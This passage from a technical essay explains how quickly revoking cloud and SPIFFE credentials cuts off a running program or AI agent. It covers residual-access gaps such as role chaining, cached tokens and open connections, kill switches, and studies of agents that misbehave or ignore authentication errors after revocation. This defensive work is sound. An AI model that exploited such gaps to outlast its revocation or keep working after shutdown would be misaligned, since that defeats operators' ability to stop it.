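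AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds after the click, to cover credentials that it issues before the policy has reached all its regions. An operator can also write the same rule by hand with any cut-off time. Once the rule is in force, AWS accepts a request only if all of these are true:

- AWS issued the credentials at or after the cut-off.
- The credentials haven't expired.
- The role's other policies allow the request.

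Suppose the billing program's machine receives credentials K1 at 09:00 and a thief copies them at 10:30. The operator clicks the button at 11:00:00, which sets the cut-off at 11:00:30. In this example, the metadata service replaces the credentials as late as AWS's documentation allows.

| Time | Thief's copy | Billing program |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | None yet | Receives K1, valid to 15:00 |
| 10:30 | Thief copies K1 | Works with K1 |
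| 11:00 | AWS starts denying K1, perhaps after a few minutes | AWS denies its requests too |
| 14:45 | Denied | Library starts looking for new credentials |
| 14:55 | Denied | Receives K2 and works again |
| 15:00 | K1 expires | Works with K2, valid to about 20:55 |

The rule only compares issue times, so it denies both the thief and the machine. The machine regains access when it receives K2. A thief who can still reach the metadata service can copy K2 too, so the operator has to block that access first.

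The 30-second margin can also lock out the machine. If the operator restarts it so quickly that AWS issues K2 at 11:00:20, the rule denies K2 and the machine needs another set. Clicking the button again later moves the cut-off forward, which denies any credentials the machine has received since the first click.

The operator should leave the policy in place until K1 expires at 15:00. If he deletes it at noon, the thief's copy works again for three hours. For employees' sessions, which can last longer, AWS's *Revoke user access* tells administrators to keep a deny policy in place for at least 12 hours.

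The button affects every person and machine using the role, and AWS warns that users may lose unsaved work. But it doesn't affect permanent keys, which have no aws:TokenIssueTime value, so a thief who has also found a permanent key can keep using it.

### Why the machine can stay locked out for hours

AWS says that legitimate users must get new credentials before they can continue working. A person can sign in again, but a machine normally has to wait for its next renewal. If the operator revokes the credentials at a random moment, and renewal comes as late as in the example, the billing program loses access for about three hours on average, and for almost six hours if AWS has just issued the credentials.

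Mogull, who trains incident responders, reports that in a teaching exercise, revoking the sessions of a small application that connected to S3 locked the application out. The metadata service kept supplying the denied credentials because it is separate from IAM, the AWS service that manages roles and policies, and the revocation doesn't prompt it to fetch new ones.

In another exercise, the operator gave the machine a new role and denied the old one all permissions. The application still failed, this time because Boto had the old credentials in memory and wasn't yet due to refresh them. Old credentials can therefore persist in both the metadata service and the program's memory, and the operator has to replace them in both.

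Uptycs measured the first of these delays. After its researcher replaced one role with another in an instance profile, the AWS console showed the new role within seconds, but the machine continued to receive the old role's credentials for up to 54 minutes, and they still worked. This was one researcher's test of a role change, not a revocation, but it suggests that the metadata service sometimes renews credentials long before the six hours are up. A program already running with Boto would still keep the old credentials until 15 minutes before they expired.

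AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM and Amazon EC2* says that after a change of role, an application has to wait for the next scheduled credential renewal unless the operator forces one. The operator can do this by detaching the instance profile from the machine and reattaching it, or by stopping and starting the machine. In *AWS Under the Hood*, Lakhera also recommends detaching and reattaching the profile after a revocation.

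That may not be enough for a program that is already running. Going by Mogull's second exercise, the metadata service would have new credentials but the program would keep using the old ones from memory, so the operator would have to restart the program as well. Stopping and starting the machine replaces the credentials in both places but causes a few minutes' downtime.

Rebooting is different from stopping and starting. It restarts the program, but in a test by Uptycs the metadata service still supplied the old role's credentials afterwards. AWS reboots the machine in one code sample, but only after replacing the whole instance profile. The replacement presumably changes which credentials the metadata service supplies, and the reboot then clears the program's memory.

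A programmer can avoid most of this by making the program request new credentials whenever AWS refuses a request. Mogull thinks few programs do so, because revocation is uncommon. A program that did would still have to wait until the metadata service had new credentials.

### Removing the role, or denying it everything

Taking away the machine's role is the slowest of the usual ways to stop it from using S3, and it does nothing about the thief. Uptycs removed a role from an instance profile but left the profile attached to the machine. For up to six hours, the machine could still use the credentials it already had to write to S3 and create a new user account. AWS told Uptycs that this was expected behaviour.

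Detaching the whole profile should stop the metadata service from supplying credentials, but it doesn't cancel any that a program or a thief has already copied. Those still work because AWS checks the role's permissions when it receives a request, and detaching the profile from one machine doesn't change those permissions. The machine loses access when its last credentials expire, since nothing replaces them.

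An operator can cut off access much faster by attaching a policy that denies the role all actions. AWS then refuses all requests made under the role, whether it issued the credentials before or after the change. The machine can still renew its credentials, but the new ones are useless. Every other machine with the same role loses access too, so an operator who wants to be able to stop a single machine should give it its own role.

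| Action at 11:00 | Thief's copy of K1 | Billing program |
|---|---|---|
| Deny older sessions | Denied within minutes | Denied within minutes, but works again once it has new credentials |
| Remove the role from the machine | Works until 15:00 | Works until 15:00, then gets no new credentials |
| Deny the role everything | Denied within minutes | Denied within minutes, and stays denied while the policy remains |

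Removing the role prevents the machine from getting new credentials, and denying older sessions makes its existing ones useless. Mogull points out that this revocation works because, with the role removed, the metadata service can't fetch replacements. Other machines with the role lose access only until they renew. The operator has to remove the role before revoking, since the machine might otherwise renew between the two steps and keep working for another six hours.

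A more precise method is to deny one machine's sessions by name. AWS recommends this when GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, reports that someone is using a machine's credentials from outside AWS. The rule specifies the role and session name, and for an EC2 machine the session name is the machine's ID, which doesn't change when credentials are renewed. The rule therefore blocks K1, K2 and every later credential for that machine, whether the thief or the machine uses them, but doesn't affect other machines with the same role. It is probably the best rule for an operator who wants to end one machine's access to AWS.

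None of these actions stops the billing program, which can still use any data it has already read and call services outside AWS that accept other credentials.

### Locking out only the thief

Mogull's exercises also include a method that blocked the thief without interrupting the application. The operator sends the machine's S3 traffic through a VPC endpoint, a private connection inside AWS (a VPC is a customer's private network in AWS). AWS adds the network's name to each request that arrives this way, so a policy can deny requests from anywhere else. K1 then works for the billing program but not on the thief's laptop.

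This is the most complicated of Mogull's options. It requires an endpoint for each AWS service that the rule covers, and it won't keep out a thief who controls another machine on the same network. But because it goes by where a request comes from, it can block a thief elsewhere without cutting off the machine, which a rule based on when the credentials were issued can't do. It works best if the operator sets it up before a theft, because the copied credentials then never work outside the network.

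A thief who acts before the operator does can escape all these measures by using the stolen role to obtain a second one, which AWS calls role chaining. The second role has its own credentials, so denying the first role's sessions doesn't cancel them. AWS describes the same gap for employees and recommends setting a source identity, a label that stays with a session from one role to the next. A policy can then deny sessions that carry the label. If nobody set it in advance, the operator has to revoke the second role's sessions too.

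### Google Cloud's and Azure's tokens

Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure also supply credentials through a local metadata service, but as bearer tokens. Google Cloud's sample response contains a token with 3,599 seconds left, or just under an hour. The metadata server gives out the same token until five minutes before it expires, and client libraries manage the tokens for most applications. A copied Google token therefore lasts between 5 and 60 minutes after the theft, or about 33 on average.

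Azure calls a machine's role a managed identity, and Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how long its tokens last. The sample response in *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM* gives a lifetime of 3,599 seconds, or about an hour. But *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions* says that Azure caches these tokens for around 24 hours, and that nobody can force a refresh before a token expires. Caching a token for a day makes sense only if it lasts longer than an hour. The sample's timestamps are from September 2017, so it may be out of date, and an operator should probably plan for a token that lasts a day.

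| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Two keys and a session token | Bearer token | Bearer token |
| Lifetime | Six hours, according to Uptycs | About an hour | An hour in the sample, but cached for around 24 hours |
| Replacement available | At least five minutes before expiry | When five minutes remain | Once the cached token has expired |

Deleting a managed identity has much the same effect as removing a role on AWS. The machine can't get new tokens, but those it already has stay valid until they expire. Some services look up the identity in Microsoft's directory and refuse the token if the identity no longer exists. Azure RBAC, Azure's permissions system, doesn't check this and accepts the token until it expires. If the thief and the machine each have a day of access left from cached tokens, both keep it after the deletion.

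Changing the identity's permissions can be faster, depending on how the operator granted them. If the identity gets its access through a group, the token lists that group. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* warns that removing the identity from the group may take several hours to take effect, because Azure keeps using the cached token. Permissions assigned directly to the identity aren't in the token, and changes to them take effect sooner. Sumarigo-MSFT (2024), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question, puts the delay for adding or removing a role assignment at up to 10 minutes.

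An operator who wants to be able to cut off an Azure machine quickly should therefore assign its permissions directly, and remove those assignments to end its access. Deleting the identity doesn't remove them automatically. Microsoft advises operators to delete leftover assignments because they count towards a limit, but a better reason is that an old token may still be able to use those permissions until it expires.

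## What does SPIFFE certificate rotation stop, and what does it leave running?

With the default settings, a stolen certificate stops working within an hour. The program it was stolen from keeps running and gets a new certificate every 30 minutes. Connections the program has already opened can stay open after the certificate used to open them expires.

SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity. A Kubernetes token or an AWS role comes from one platform, but a program can use a SPIFFE identity across several clouds and on its owner's machines. SPIRE, the SPIFFE Runtime Environment, is the standard's reference implementation.

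The designers' main reason for short lifetimes is again theft, as both the SPIFFE identity specification and Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, explain.

### How the billing program gets its certificate

Suppose the billing program now uses SPIRE to identify itself to the address service. It has a SPIFFE ID, a name made up of the company's domain and a path such as billing/payments. To prove the name is its own, it presents an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which is either a certificate with a private key or a signed token. By default, certificates last an hour and tokens last five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

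The SPIRE server is the issuer. It keeps the signing keys and a list of registration entries, which specify the workloads that may have each identity. As SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* explains, an entry contains a SPIFFE ID, a parent ID and one or more selectors. The parent ID determines which machines can supply the identity, and the selectors are properties that the workload must have. In an example from Vega, a program gets the billing/payments identity if it meets all of these conditions:

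- It runs on an AWS machine in a particular security group.
- Its Kubernetes pod is in the namespace "payments".
- The pod uses the service account "pay-svc".
- Its container comes from the image with the ID 442ca9.

Each machine also runs a SPIRE agent, here called the node agent to distinguish it from AI agents. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how it works. When the node agent starts, it proves to the server which machine it is on. On AWS, it presents an identity document issued by AWS, which the server checks with AWS. The server then gives the node agent a certificate of its own and the registration entries for that machine. The node agent requests a certificate for each entry and caches them, so the billing program's certificate may be ready before the program asks for it.

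The program requests its certificate through the Workload API, a local interface that requires no password or key. The node agent gets the program's process ID from the operating system and uses it to look up the program's user account, service account and container image. If these match an entry, the agent gives the program the certificate and its private key.

The node agent replaces a certificate halfway through its lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. A one-hour certificate issued at 10:00 is therefore replaced at 10:30. The program normally keeps its connection to the Workload API open, and the node agent sends the new certificate over it. A thief who copies a certificate before it is replaced can use the copy for another 30 to 60 minutes, depending on when they took it. If the server is down at 10:30, the node agent has 30 minutes to keep retrying before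 the old certificate expires.

Operators who want programs to survive longer outages can set an availability target of 24 hours or more. The node agent then renews a certificate when that much time remains, as long as at least 12 hours pass between issue and renewal. With a 36-hour certificate and a 24-hour target, it renews after 12 hours, so the program's certificate always has at least 24 hours left. Someone who steals the certificate can therefore use it for at least 24 hours, and so can a program that the operator has decided to cut off.

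### Why a misbehaving program still qualifies

The check verifies which program is running and where, but not what the program does. Suppose a fault or an intruder makes the billing program copy the entire address list. The program still runs on the same machine, in the same namespace, under the same service account and from the same image, so it meets all four of Vega's conditions and gets its next certificate on time.

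Vega lists as a design goal that "every workload is continuously verified for integrity", which suggests a stronger test than the selectors provide. The node agent checks a program when it calls the Workload API, and the standard advises programs to keep that call open, so a renewal may arrive without another check. Repeating the check would rarely change the result, because properties such as a workload's ID and region seldom change while it runs, as the SPIFFE identity specification notes.

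If an intruder starts his own program on the machine from another image, the check can stop the node agent from giving it the billing identity. This depends on which selectors the operator chooses, because an entry that specifies only a user account will match every program running under that account. The check doesn't help if the intruder runs his code inside the billing program.

The same applies to AI agents. *Agent Governance with SPIFFE and SPIRE*, a guide from TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI agents, suggests selectors such as the service account, namespace and container image. An agent that follows malicious instructions from a web page will still match all of them. The guide also says that, because of rotation, the agent "never experiences a credential-expiry event". This is also true of an agent that has gone wrong.

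### Deleting the registration entry

An operator can stop the renewals by deleting the billing program's registration entry. By default, the server reloads its entries every five seconds and the node agent contacts the server every five seconds, so the deletion should reach the node agent within about 10 seconds. It can take longer if the node agent has lost contact with the server, because the wait between retries can grow to about four minutes.

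The program still has its current certificate. The SPIFFE Workload API specification says that a program "SHOULD cease using" a certificate when the node agent withdraws it, but the node agent can't enforce this because the program already has the private key. A well-written client library may stop using the certificate within seconds, but a program that ignores the withdrawal can keep using it until it expires, 30 to 60 minutes after the deletion.

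Other services check the certificate offline, so they will accept it until it expires. The SPIFFE identity specification warns that revoking a claim in an SVID on a live system takes time, because every SVID with the old claim has to expire first.

TrueFoundry nevertheless calls deleting the entry "a per-instance kill switch" and says that instances stop receiving SVIDs at the next rotation. An hour-long certificate still has 30 minutes left at that point. Deleting the entry also affects every instance that matches it, so it works on a single instance only if the operator has written the entry to match that instance alone. If a program matches several entries, the operator has to delete all of them.

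SPIRE lets an operator give the entry an expiry time, but its documentation describes this setting as "a data management feature and not a security feature". The setting removes old entries from the database, and an operator shouldn't count on it to cut off access at a particular moment.

### Evicting or banning the node agent

The operator can also act against the whole machine by evicting its node agent. This removes the server's record that the agent has proved its identity, but the agent can come back by proving its identity again, according to the SPIRE code documentation on pkg.go.dev. If it returns before the billing program's certificate expires, the program will probably keep running without interruption.

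SPIRE's developers have tried to reduce the interruption. *spire-agent*, a change to SPIRE's code proposed by the developer sorindumitru, would have an evicted node agent prove its identity again without restarting, to avoid delays in the programs that depend on it. A node agent that joined with a join token, a secret that works only once, can't do this and stays out until somebody gives it a new token.

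A ban removes the node agent and prevents it from rejoining. Eviction is also how an operator lifts a ban, so someone who bans a machine and then evicts it as an extra precaution undoes the ban.

Banning a node agent is a reasonable response to a compromised machine but a clumsy way to cut off one program. It stops every workload on that machine from getting a new certificate through the agent, but workloads that already have one can use it until it expires. The ban doesn't apply to other machines, so if Kubernetes restarts the billing program on another node that its entry covers, the program gets a new certificate there.

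### Stopping the process

Killing the process stops the billing program immediately. The operating system closes its connections, and any copy of the private key in its memory is gone. A thief's copy on another machine still works until the certificate expires.

When an operator kills a process, Kubernetes may start a replacement, which meets the same conditions and gets a certificate within seconds. To keep the replacement from getting one, the operator can delete the registration entry first, wait until the node agent has received the change, and then kill the process. Unless the operator also tells Kubernetes not to restart the process, a replacement may still run without a SPIFFE identity and do anything that doesn't require one.

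The table shows what happens if the operator acts at 10:05 and the billing program received its current certificate at 10:00.

| Action at 10:05 | Current certificate | New certificates | Open connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry | Works until 11:00 | None | Stay open |
| Evict the node agent | Works until 11:00 | Resume once the node agent returns | Stay open |
| Ban the node agent | Works until 11:00 | None on this machine | Stay open |
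| Kill the process | Only a copy elsewhere works, until 11:00 | A restarted program gets one | Close |

### Cancelling a certificate before it expires

Some SPIFFE issuers can revoke a single certificate. Teleport's *Workload Identity Revocations* describes one that publishes a signed list of revoked certificates. Teleport says that short lifetimes usually make revocation unnecessary, and that services have to support such lists explicitly, which many don't. Revocation would have no effect unless the address service checked the list.

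SPIRE also lets an operator revoke an old signing key after switching to a new one. The server removes the old key from the set that services trust, so they reject every certificate signed with it. This affects every workload that hasn't yet received a certificate signed with the new key. The billing program will also receive a new certificate unless the operator has deleted its entry, so revoking the key alone would interrupt it only briefly.

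### Connections that outlast the certificate

The billing program may keep its access after the certificate expires at 11:00, through a connection it opened earlier. The program and the address service use TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary websites, and check each other's certificates during the handshake that starts a connection. *Inbound*, gnomesofzurich's guide to accepting SPIFFE certificates, describes how the application then takes the caller's identity from the validated certificate.

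The handshake also produces temporary keys, which encrypt everything the two programs send afterwards. TLS normally doesn't check the certificate again, so its expiry has no effect on an open connection. Programs often keep connections open for hours or days because each new handshake takes time. Rotation doesn't close these connections either. The billing program uses its new certificate for the next connection it opens and may keep using the old connection.

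The address service can limit this by closing every connection after a fixed time, say 15 minutes. A program with a valid certificate reconnects, but one whose certificate has expired fails the new handshake. The service, or a proxy in front of it, has to enforce the limit, since a misbehaving program can't be relied on to close its own connection.

Here is the full example, in which the operator deletes the registration entry and does nothing else.

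| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The program receives certificate A, valid to 10:00 |
| 09:30 | It receives B, valid to 10:30 |
| 10:00 | It receives C, valid to 11:00 |
| 10:05 | The operator deletes the entry, and the node agent learns of this within about 10 seconds |
| 10:30 | C would normally be due for replacement, but no new certificate arrives |
| 10:59 | The program opens a connection with C |
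| 11:00 | C expires, and the address service refuses new connections |
| 11:14 | With a 15-minute limit, the service closes the connection from 10:59 |
| Next day | Without a limit, that connection may still be open |

At ten lookups a second, the program can make 33,000 lookups between the deletion and 11:00, more than enough to copy the addresses of 20,000 customers. The 15-minute limit allows another 8,400 before 11:14. Without that limit, the program can make 36,000 more every hour until something else closes the connection.

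A connection limit can't cut the program off before 11:00, because the program can reconnect with certificate C until then. A connection opened just before 11:00 can stay open past that time for up to the length of the limit. The service could avoid this delay by noting the certificate's expiry time at the handshake and closing the connection at that time.

TLS can also let a client resume an earlier session without presenting its certificate again. If the address service allows this, it has to check the original certificate's expiry time whenever a session resumes, or the program may get around the limit.

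### Checking every request

Tokens avoid most of these problems because the program sends one with each request. If the billing program uses five-minute SPIFFE tokens and the address service checks them every time, the program loses access shortly after 10:10, even over an open connection. But these are bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. Vega therefore recommends certificates whenever possible, although they are slower to cut off a running program. A newer, optional format, the WIT-SVID, ties a token to a private key and could offer both protection against theft and a faster cutoff.

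The address service can also refuse the billing program's SPIFFE ID. SPIFFE and SPIRE don't manage access rights, so the rule for this has to be in the service itself or in separate software. Vega describes a proxy that checks each request against an access policy before passing it on. If the operator adds a rule against billing/payments there, the proxy can refuse the program's next request even while certificate C is valid and the connection is open. The rule still works after renewal because every new certificate contains the same ID, but the operator has to add a rule at each service the program can reach.

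## When does expiry end a running holder's access?

A running program loses access at expiry only if it doesn't get a replacement credential in time. Apart from accidents, such as the Kubernetes program that never rereads its token file, this happens when the issuer refuses to renew the credential or the runtime can't reach the issuer. Otherwise the program keeps its access for as long as it runs, however short the credential's lifetime is.

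In the billing program example, tokens last 60 minutes and the runtime renews them after 48 minutes. Token A is valid until minute 60. The table shows the outcomes of three situations at minute 30.

| At minute 30 | Renewal at minute 48 | Billing program's access |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | Succeeds | Continues indefinitely |
| The operator tells the issuer to refuse renewals | Refused | Ends after a delay, when token A expires at minute 60 |
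| The runtime loses contact with the issuer | Fails, as do the retries | Lapses by default at minute 60, unless contact returns first |

A refusal and an outage look the same from the address service, which stops receiving valid tokens in both cases. A refusal lasts until somebody reverses it, but if the issuer comes back from an outage at minute 90, the runtime gets a new token and the billing program resumes work without anyone deciding that it should.

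### How long access lasts after a refusal

After a refusal, the program can keep using the token it already has, and sometimes it can keep its access for a while after that token expires. An upper limit on this residual access is the sum of four periods:

residual access ≤ remaining lifetime + clock tolerance + cached decisions + permitted age of open connections

Suppose the address service accepts a token for up to five minutes after its expiry time, in case the clocks differ. To save work, it also caches each acceptance for five minutes and doesn't check the expiry time again during that period. It closes every connection after 15 minutes. If the operator stops the renewals at minute 30, the worst case is as follows.

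| Period | Length | Access could last until |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining lifetime of token A | 30 min | Minute 60 |
| Clock tolerance | 5 min | Minute 65 |
| Cached decision | 5 min | Minute 70 |
| Connection opened at the last moment | 15 min | Minute 85 |

The program could therefore keep its access for 55 minutes after the refusal. Token A had 30 minutes left, but a token can have from 12 to 60, so the total ranges from 37 to 85 minutes. These times are measured from when every server that can issue the program's tokens has received the refusal. If the address service doesn't limit the age of connections, the total is unlimited.

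Cutting the token's lifetime from 60 minutes to 10 reduces the longest wait from 85 minutes to 35, but cutting it again to one minute only reduces the wait to 26, because the address service's own settings add 25 minutes. The service would remove 20 of those minutes if it dropped cached decisions and closed connections when the token expired.

Cached decisions are the easiest of the four to overlook. Zhu and Wang (2026) say in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that these decisions can outlast a revoked token, as can work a service has already accepted.

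### Refusing at the issuer or denying at the verifier

The operator can also tell the address service to deny the billing program, as in the AWS and SPIFFE examples. The sum then no longer includes the remaining lifetime, only the time the rule takes to reach the service plus any time added by cached decisions and open connections that the service doesn't check again. If the rule takes a minute to arrive, access ends after one minute at a service that checks every request against its current rules. With the caching and connection settings above, it could take 21 minutes.

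| | Refuse renewal at the issuer | Deny at the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who must learn of the decision | The issuer | Every service the program uses |
| Access ends after | 37–85 min | 1–21 min |
| At a service that the operator forgot | Access still ends | Access continues |
| At a service that is cut off from the network | Access still ends | Access continues, unless the service denies by default |

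An operator in a hurry should do both. Denial is faster, and refusal covers the services that the denial didn't reach.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose a strict form of denial. A checkpoint looks up the agent's current permission in the same step in which it commits the agent's action, so the action never relies on an earlier decision. If the checkpoint can't get current information, it blocks the action. This works only if every action that matters passes through such a checkpoint, which Zhu and Wang state as an assumption.

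*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design that keeps an AI agent's keys in secure hardware, cuts off access on the agent's side instead. When the company's identity provider revokes the agent's access, it signals the component that holds the agent's keys, and that component destroys them. The agent's existing tokens should then become useless, because each is tied to a key the agent can no longer use. If the signal doesn't arrive, the agent keeps its tokens until they expire.

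### Is expiry a "soft revoke"?

The case for calling expiry a "soft revoke" is that an operator can end a program's access by letting its credentials run out. The operator doesn't have to know which services the program uses or find every copy of its token, because every service eventually stops accepting the token, including those that check tokens offline. The IETF proposal by Kasselman and colleagues comes close to this view when it describes short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation.

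The objection is that the issuer's refusal to renew ends the billing program's access, rather than the expiry itself. The program's tokens expire all the time without affecting it, and the last one expires in the same way as the others. The only difference is that the issuer has refused to replace it.

The objection seems right. Refusing a new token would achieve little without expiry, since the program could keep using its last one forever, so "soft revoke" is a fair name for refusal and expiry together. But an operator who has only set a short lifetime hasn't revoked anything.

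Okta, which sells identity software, has a kill switch for AI agents. To use it, an administrator manually disables the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but those it already has stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator explicitly revokes them too.

Suppose the tokens last an hour. An administrator starts disabling components at 14:00 and disables the third at 14:06, but the agent fetched a token at 14:05. That token works until 15:05 unless someone revokes it. Any other agents that use the same authorisation server can't renew their tokens either.

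As of June 2026, nothing triggered Okta's switch automatically, not even a policy violation. Okta said it planned to add automatic triggers and advised customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and a manual procedure. If an agent that renews its token every 48 minutes starts to misbehave at 02:00 and nobody reads the alert until 08:00, the agent will receive seven or eight new tokens in between. The issuer could stop the agent by refusing any of those renewals, but it has no reason to refuse.

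### How much can an agent do before it loses access?

A fast program can do a lot between a refusal and the end of its access. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulates this period for four ways of ending an agent's access, measuring time in ticks, which can stand for any real interval. In the most striking scenario, a single agent updates sales records at 100 operations per tick, and the issuer revokes its permission at tick 0.

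| Method | What ends the agent's access | Operations after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | The credential expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Periodic check | A check every 23 ticks, plus one tick of network delay | 2,400 |
| Prompt notification | A message that arrives after 5 ticks | 500 |
| Operation limit | The credential runs out after 50 operations | 50 |

Parakhin, who works at Okta, ran each method ten times and got identical totals because nothing in this scenario is random. Parakhin accepts that the zero variance follows from the fixed schedule. The first three totals are the agent's speed multiplied by the delay, such as 100 × 60 for the lease, and the last is the limit. The simulation therefore confirms that the program does the arithmetic correctly, but it isn't evidence about how real agents or issuers behave.

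The totals also depend on when the issuer revokes permission. Here it does so at tick 0, the worst moment, because the agent's lease is brand new. If the agent renewed at 80% of the lifetime and revocation came at a random moment, the lease would have 36 ticks left on average, and the agent would complete 3,600 operations. The operation limit is also measured in its worst case, since the agent hasn't used any of its 50 operations when the issuer revokes its permission.

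All four methods depend on somebody revoking the permission. If nobody had done so, the agent would have received a new lease or another 50 operations, and completed 12,000 operations by the end of the 120-tick run.

Operation limits have a clear advantage only when agents are fast. In another scenario, ten bank agents each acted about once every two ticks. They completed about 30 operations after revocation under the lease and 32 under the operation limit, compared with 15 under prompt notification. The limit did no better than the lease because, at that speed, an agent takes about 120 ticks to complete 60 operations, and the lease also lasted 120 ticks. In a third scenario, the operation limit did 184 times better than the lease, but the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the run only 300, so the lease never expired.

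Parakhin concludes that agents performing more than about ten operations a second shouldn't have credentials limited only by time. Limiting the number of operations is reasonable where each does similar harm, but Parakhin points out that an agent with 50 operations left could choose the 50 most damaging ones. The limit can also slow the agent down. At 100 operations per tick, the agent uses up its 50 in half a tick and has to ask for more. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2%, since one operation in 50 requires a renewal. But if each renewal takes a full tick, as Parakhin assumes, and the agent has to wait for it, it will work at a third of its normal speed.

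### Leases and silence

The idea that access should lapse by default goes back at least to file systems of the 1980s. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a way for workstations to keep local copies of files from a central server without ever using an outdated copy. The server gives each workstation a lease along with the file. While the lease lasts, the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval.

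In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file. If it uses the program again five seconds later, it can rely on its copy without asking the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server first. If someone installs a new version while the workstation is unreachable, the server can't get the workstation's approval, but it only has to wait for the lease to expire, at most ten seconds.

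Expiry works here because a crashed workstation can't renew its lease. Gray and Cheriton note that a running client set to renew in advance will keep doing so even when it isn't using the files. To deal with this, their server grants no new leases on a file while a change to it is waiting. For widely shared files, the server extends everyone's leases at regular intervals and leaves out any file it is about to change.

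Gray and Cheriton also rely on each workstation to respect its own lease and to stop using it a little early to allow for differences between clocks. An operator can't expect the same of a misbehaving program, so the verifier has to enforce the expiry time. Any clock tolerance at the verifier then gives the program extra time.

### Whose silence should count?

A lease lapses when its holder stops renewing it. An operator may instead want a program to lose access when the operator goes silent, for instance because an attack has cut off the operations team. Short-lived credentials don't do this by themselves. The billing program's renewals depend on the issuer, which may run in a different building or at a cloud company. The program therefore keeps its access if the team is cut off but the issuer keeps running, and loses it if the issuer fails while the team is at work.

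The team's silence will end the program's access only if each renewal depends on something that only the team can supply. The issuer could, for example, refuse to renew the token unless a team member had approved the program in the past 24 hours. If the last approval came at 09:00 on Monday, the issuer would refuse renewals from 09:00 on Tuesday, and the current token would expire 12 to 60 minutes later. But if the team wrote a script to send the approval every morning, the program would keep its access for as long as the script ran.

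### Heartbeats for groups of AI agents

AI agents can start other agents and give them credentials, which may remain valid after the operator has shut down the agent that started them. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 agents to repair a company's software and then begins to introduce security flaws. The operator stops the assistant, but the 50 agents carry on because their tokens are valid for an hour.

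Deochake's solution makes the children's credentials depend on the parent. With the recommended settings, the parent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, a short message containing the number of the current ten-second interval. A child attaches the latest heartbeat when it identifies itself to a service. The service accepts the child only if all of these are true:

- The heartbeat is at most three intervals old.
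- The parent's signature on it is genuine.
- The child's credential belongs to that parent.
- The child has signed the heartbeat together with a random number that the service has just chosen.

The service can check a heartbeat without contacting anyone, because it needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. If the parent stops, the service accepts its last heartbeat for up to 40 seconds, because the maximum age is 30 seconds and counting in whole intervals can add ten more. Clock differences can extend this further. In Deochake's tests, the longest measured time was 39.2 seconds, but it rose to 70 when the service's clock was 30 seconds slow.

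Deochake also tried this with five agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. After he killed the parent, agents with ordinary OAuth tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds he recorded. Agents with heartbeat credentials, set to allow at most 20 seconds of further access, made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the heartbeats limited how long the agents could continue without slowing them down.

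If anything, the comparison understates how many calls the agents could make with OAuth tokens, since at the same speed they would have made about 14,000 in the full hour. Deochake also assumes that they lose access after an hour, which is true only if their runtime can't renew the tokens. His comparison table makes the same assumption about SPIFFE certificates, which SPIRE also renews automatically.

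Heartbeats don't require the child agents to cooperate. In another test, Deochake instructed an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep working. The agent kept trying, but after the last heartbeat expired, its next ten calls all failed.

Access expires when the parent stops signing heartbeats, so somebody still has to stop the parent. Deochake says the system doesn't detect misbehaviour, and that the total exposure is the time until someone shuts the parent down plus the time the last heartbeat takes to expire. If nobody notices a problem for six hours, the extra 40 seconds hardly matter. Until someone shuts it down, the parent signs 8,640 heartbeats a day, which is automatic renewal again with a shorter interval. An attacker who stole the parent's signing key could also forge heartbeats after the parent had stopped, so Deochake wants the key kept in protected hardware.

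### What an issuer outage costs

If access lapses whenever renewal fails, an issuer outage also stops programs that nobody wanted to stop. With 60-minute tokens renewed after 48 minutes, every program keeps access through an outage of up to 12 minutes, and all of them lose it if the outage lasts more than an hour. For outages between those lengths, the share that loses access depends on how old the tokens were when the outage began. If renewals are evenly spread, a 30-minute outage stops 38% of programs.

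| Lifetime | Outage that every program survives | Programs stopped by a 30-minute outage | Time left on the token after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 2 min | All | 2–10 min |
| 60 min | 12 min | 38% | 12–60 min |
| 2.5 h | 30 min | None | 30 min–2.5 h |
| 24 h | 4.8 h | None | 4.8–24 h |

An operator who has been through a 30-minute outage has a strong reason to choose 2.5-hour tokens, but after refusing to renew one, the operator may have to wait up to 2.5 hours for the holder's access to end. SPIRE's availability target involves the same tradeoff over a longer period, since it keeps at least 24 hours of validity on every certificate.

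Outages are probably a stronger reason for long credential lifetimes than the work of renewing them. Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases would put only 4.5% more traffic on their file server than leases that never expired. That figure comes from one small system in 1989, but a modern issuer that renews a token once an hour does far less work per program.

Renewing hour-long tokens at the halfway point is a better way to survive a 30-minute outage than lengthening their lifetime, because access still ends within an hour of a refusal. But it never ends less than 30 minutes after the refusal. This minimum is unavoidable where services check tokens offline, because a token that preserves a well-behaved program's access through a 30-minute outage also gives a refused program 30 more minutes of access.

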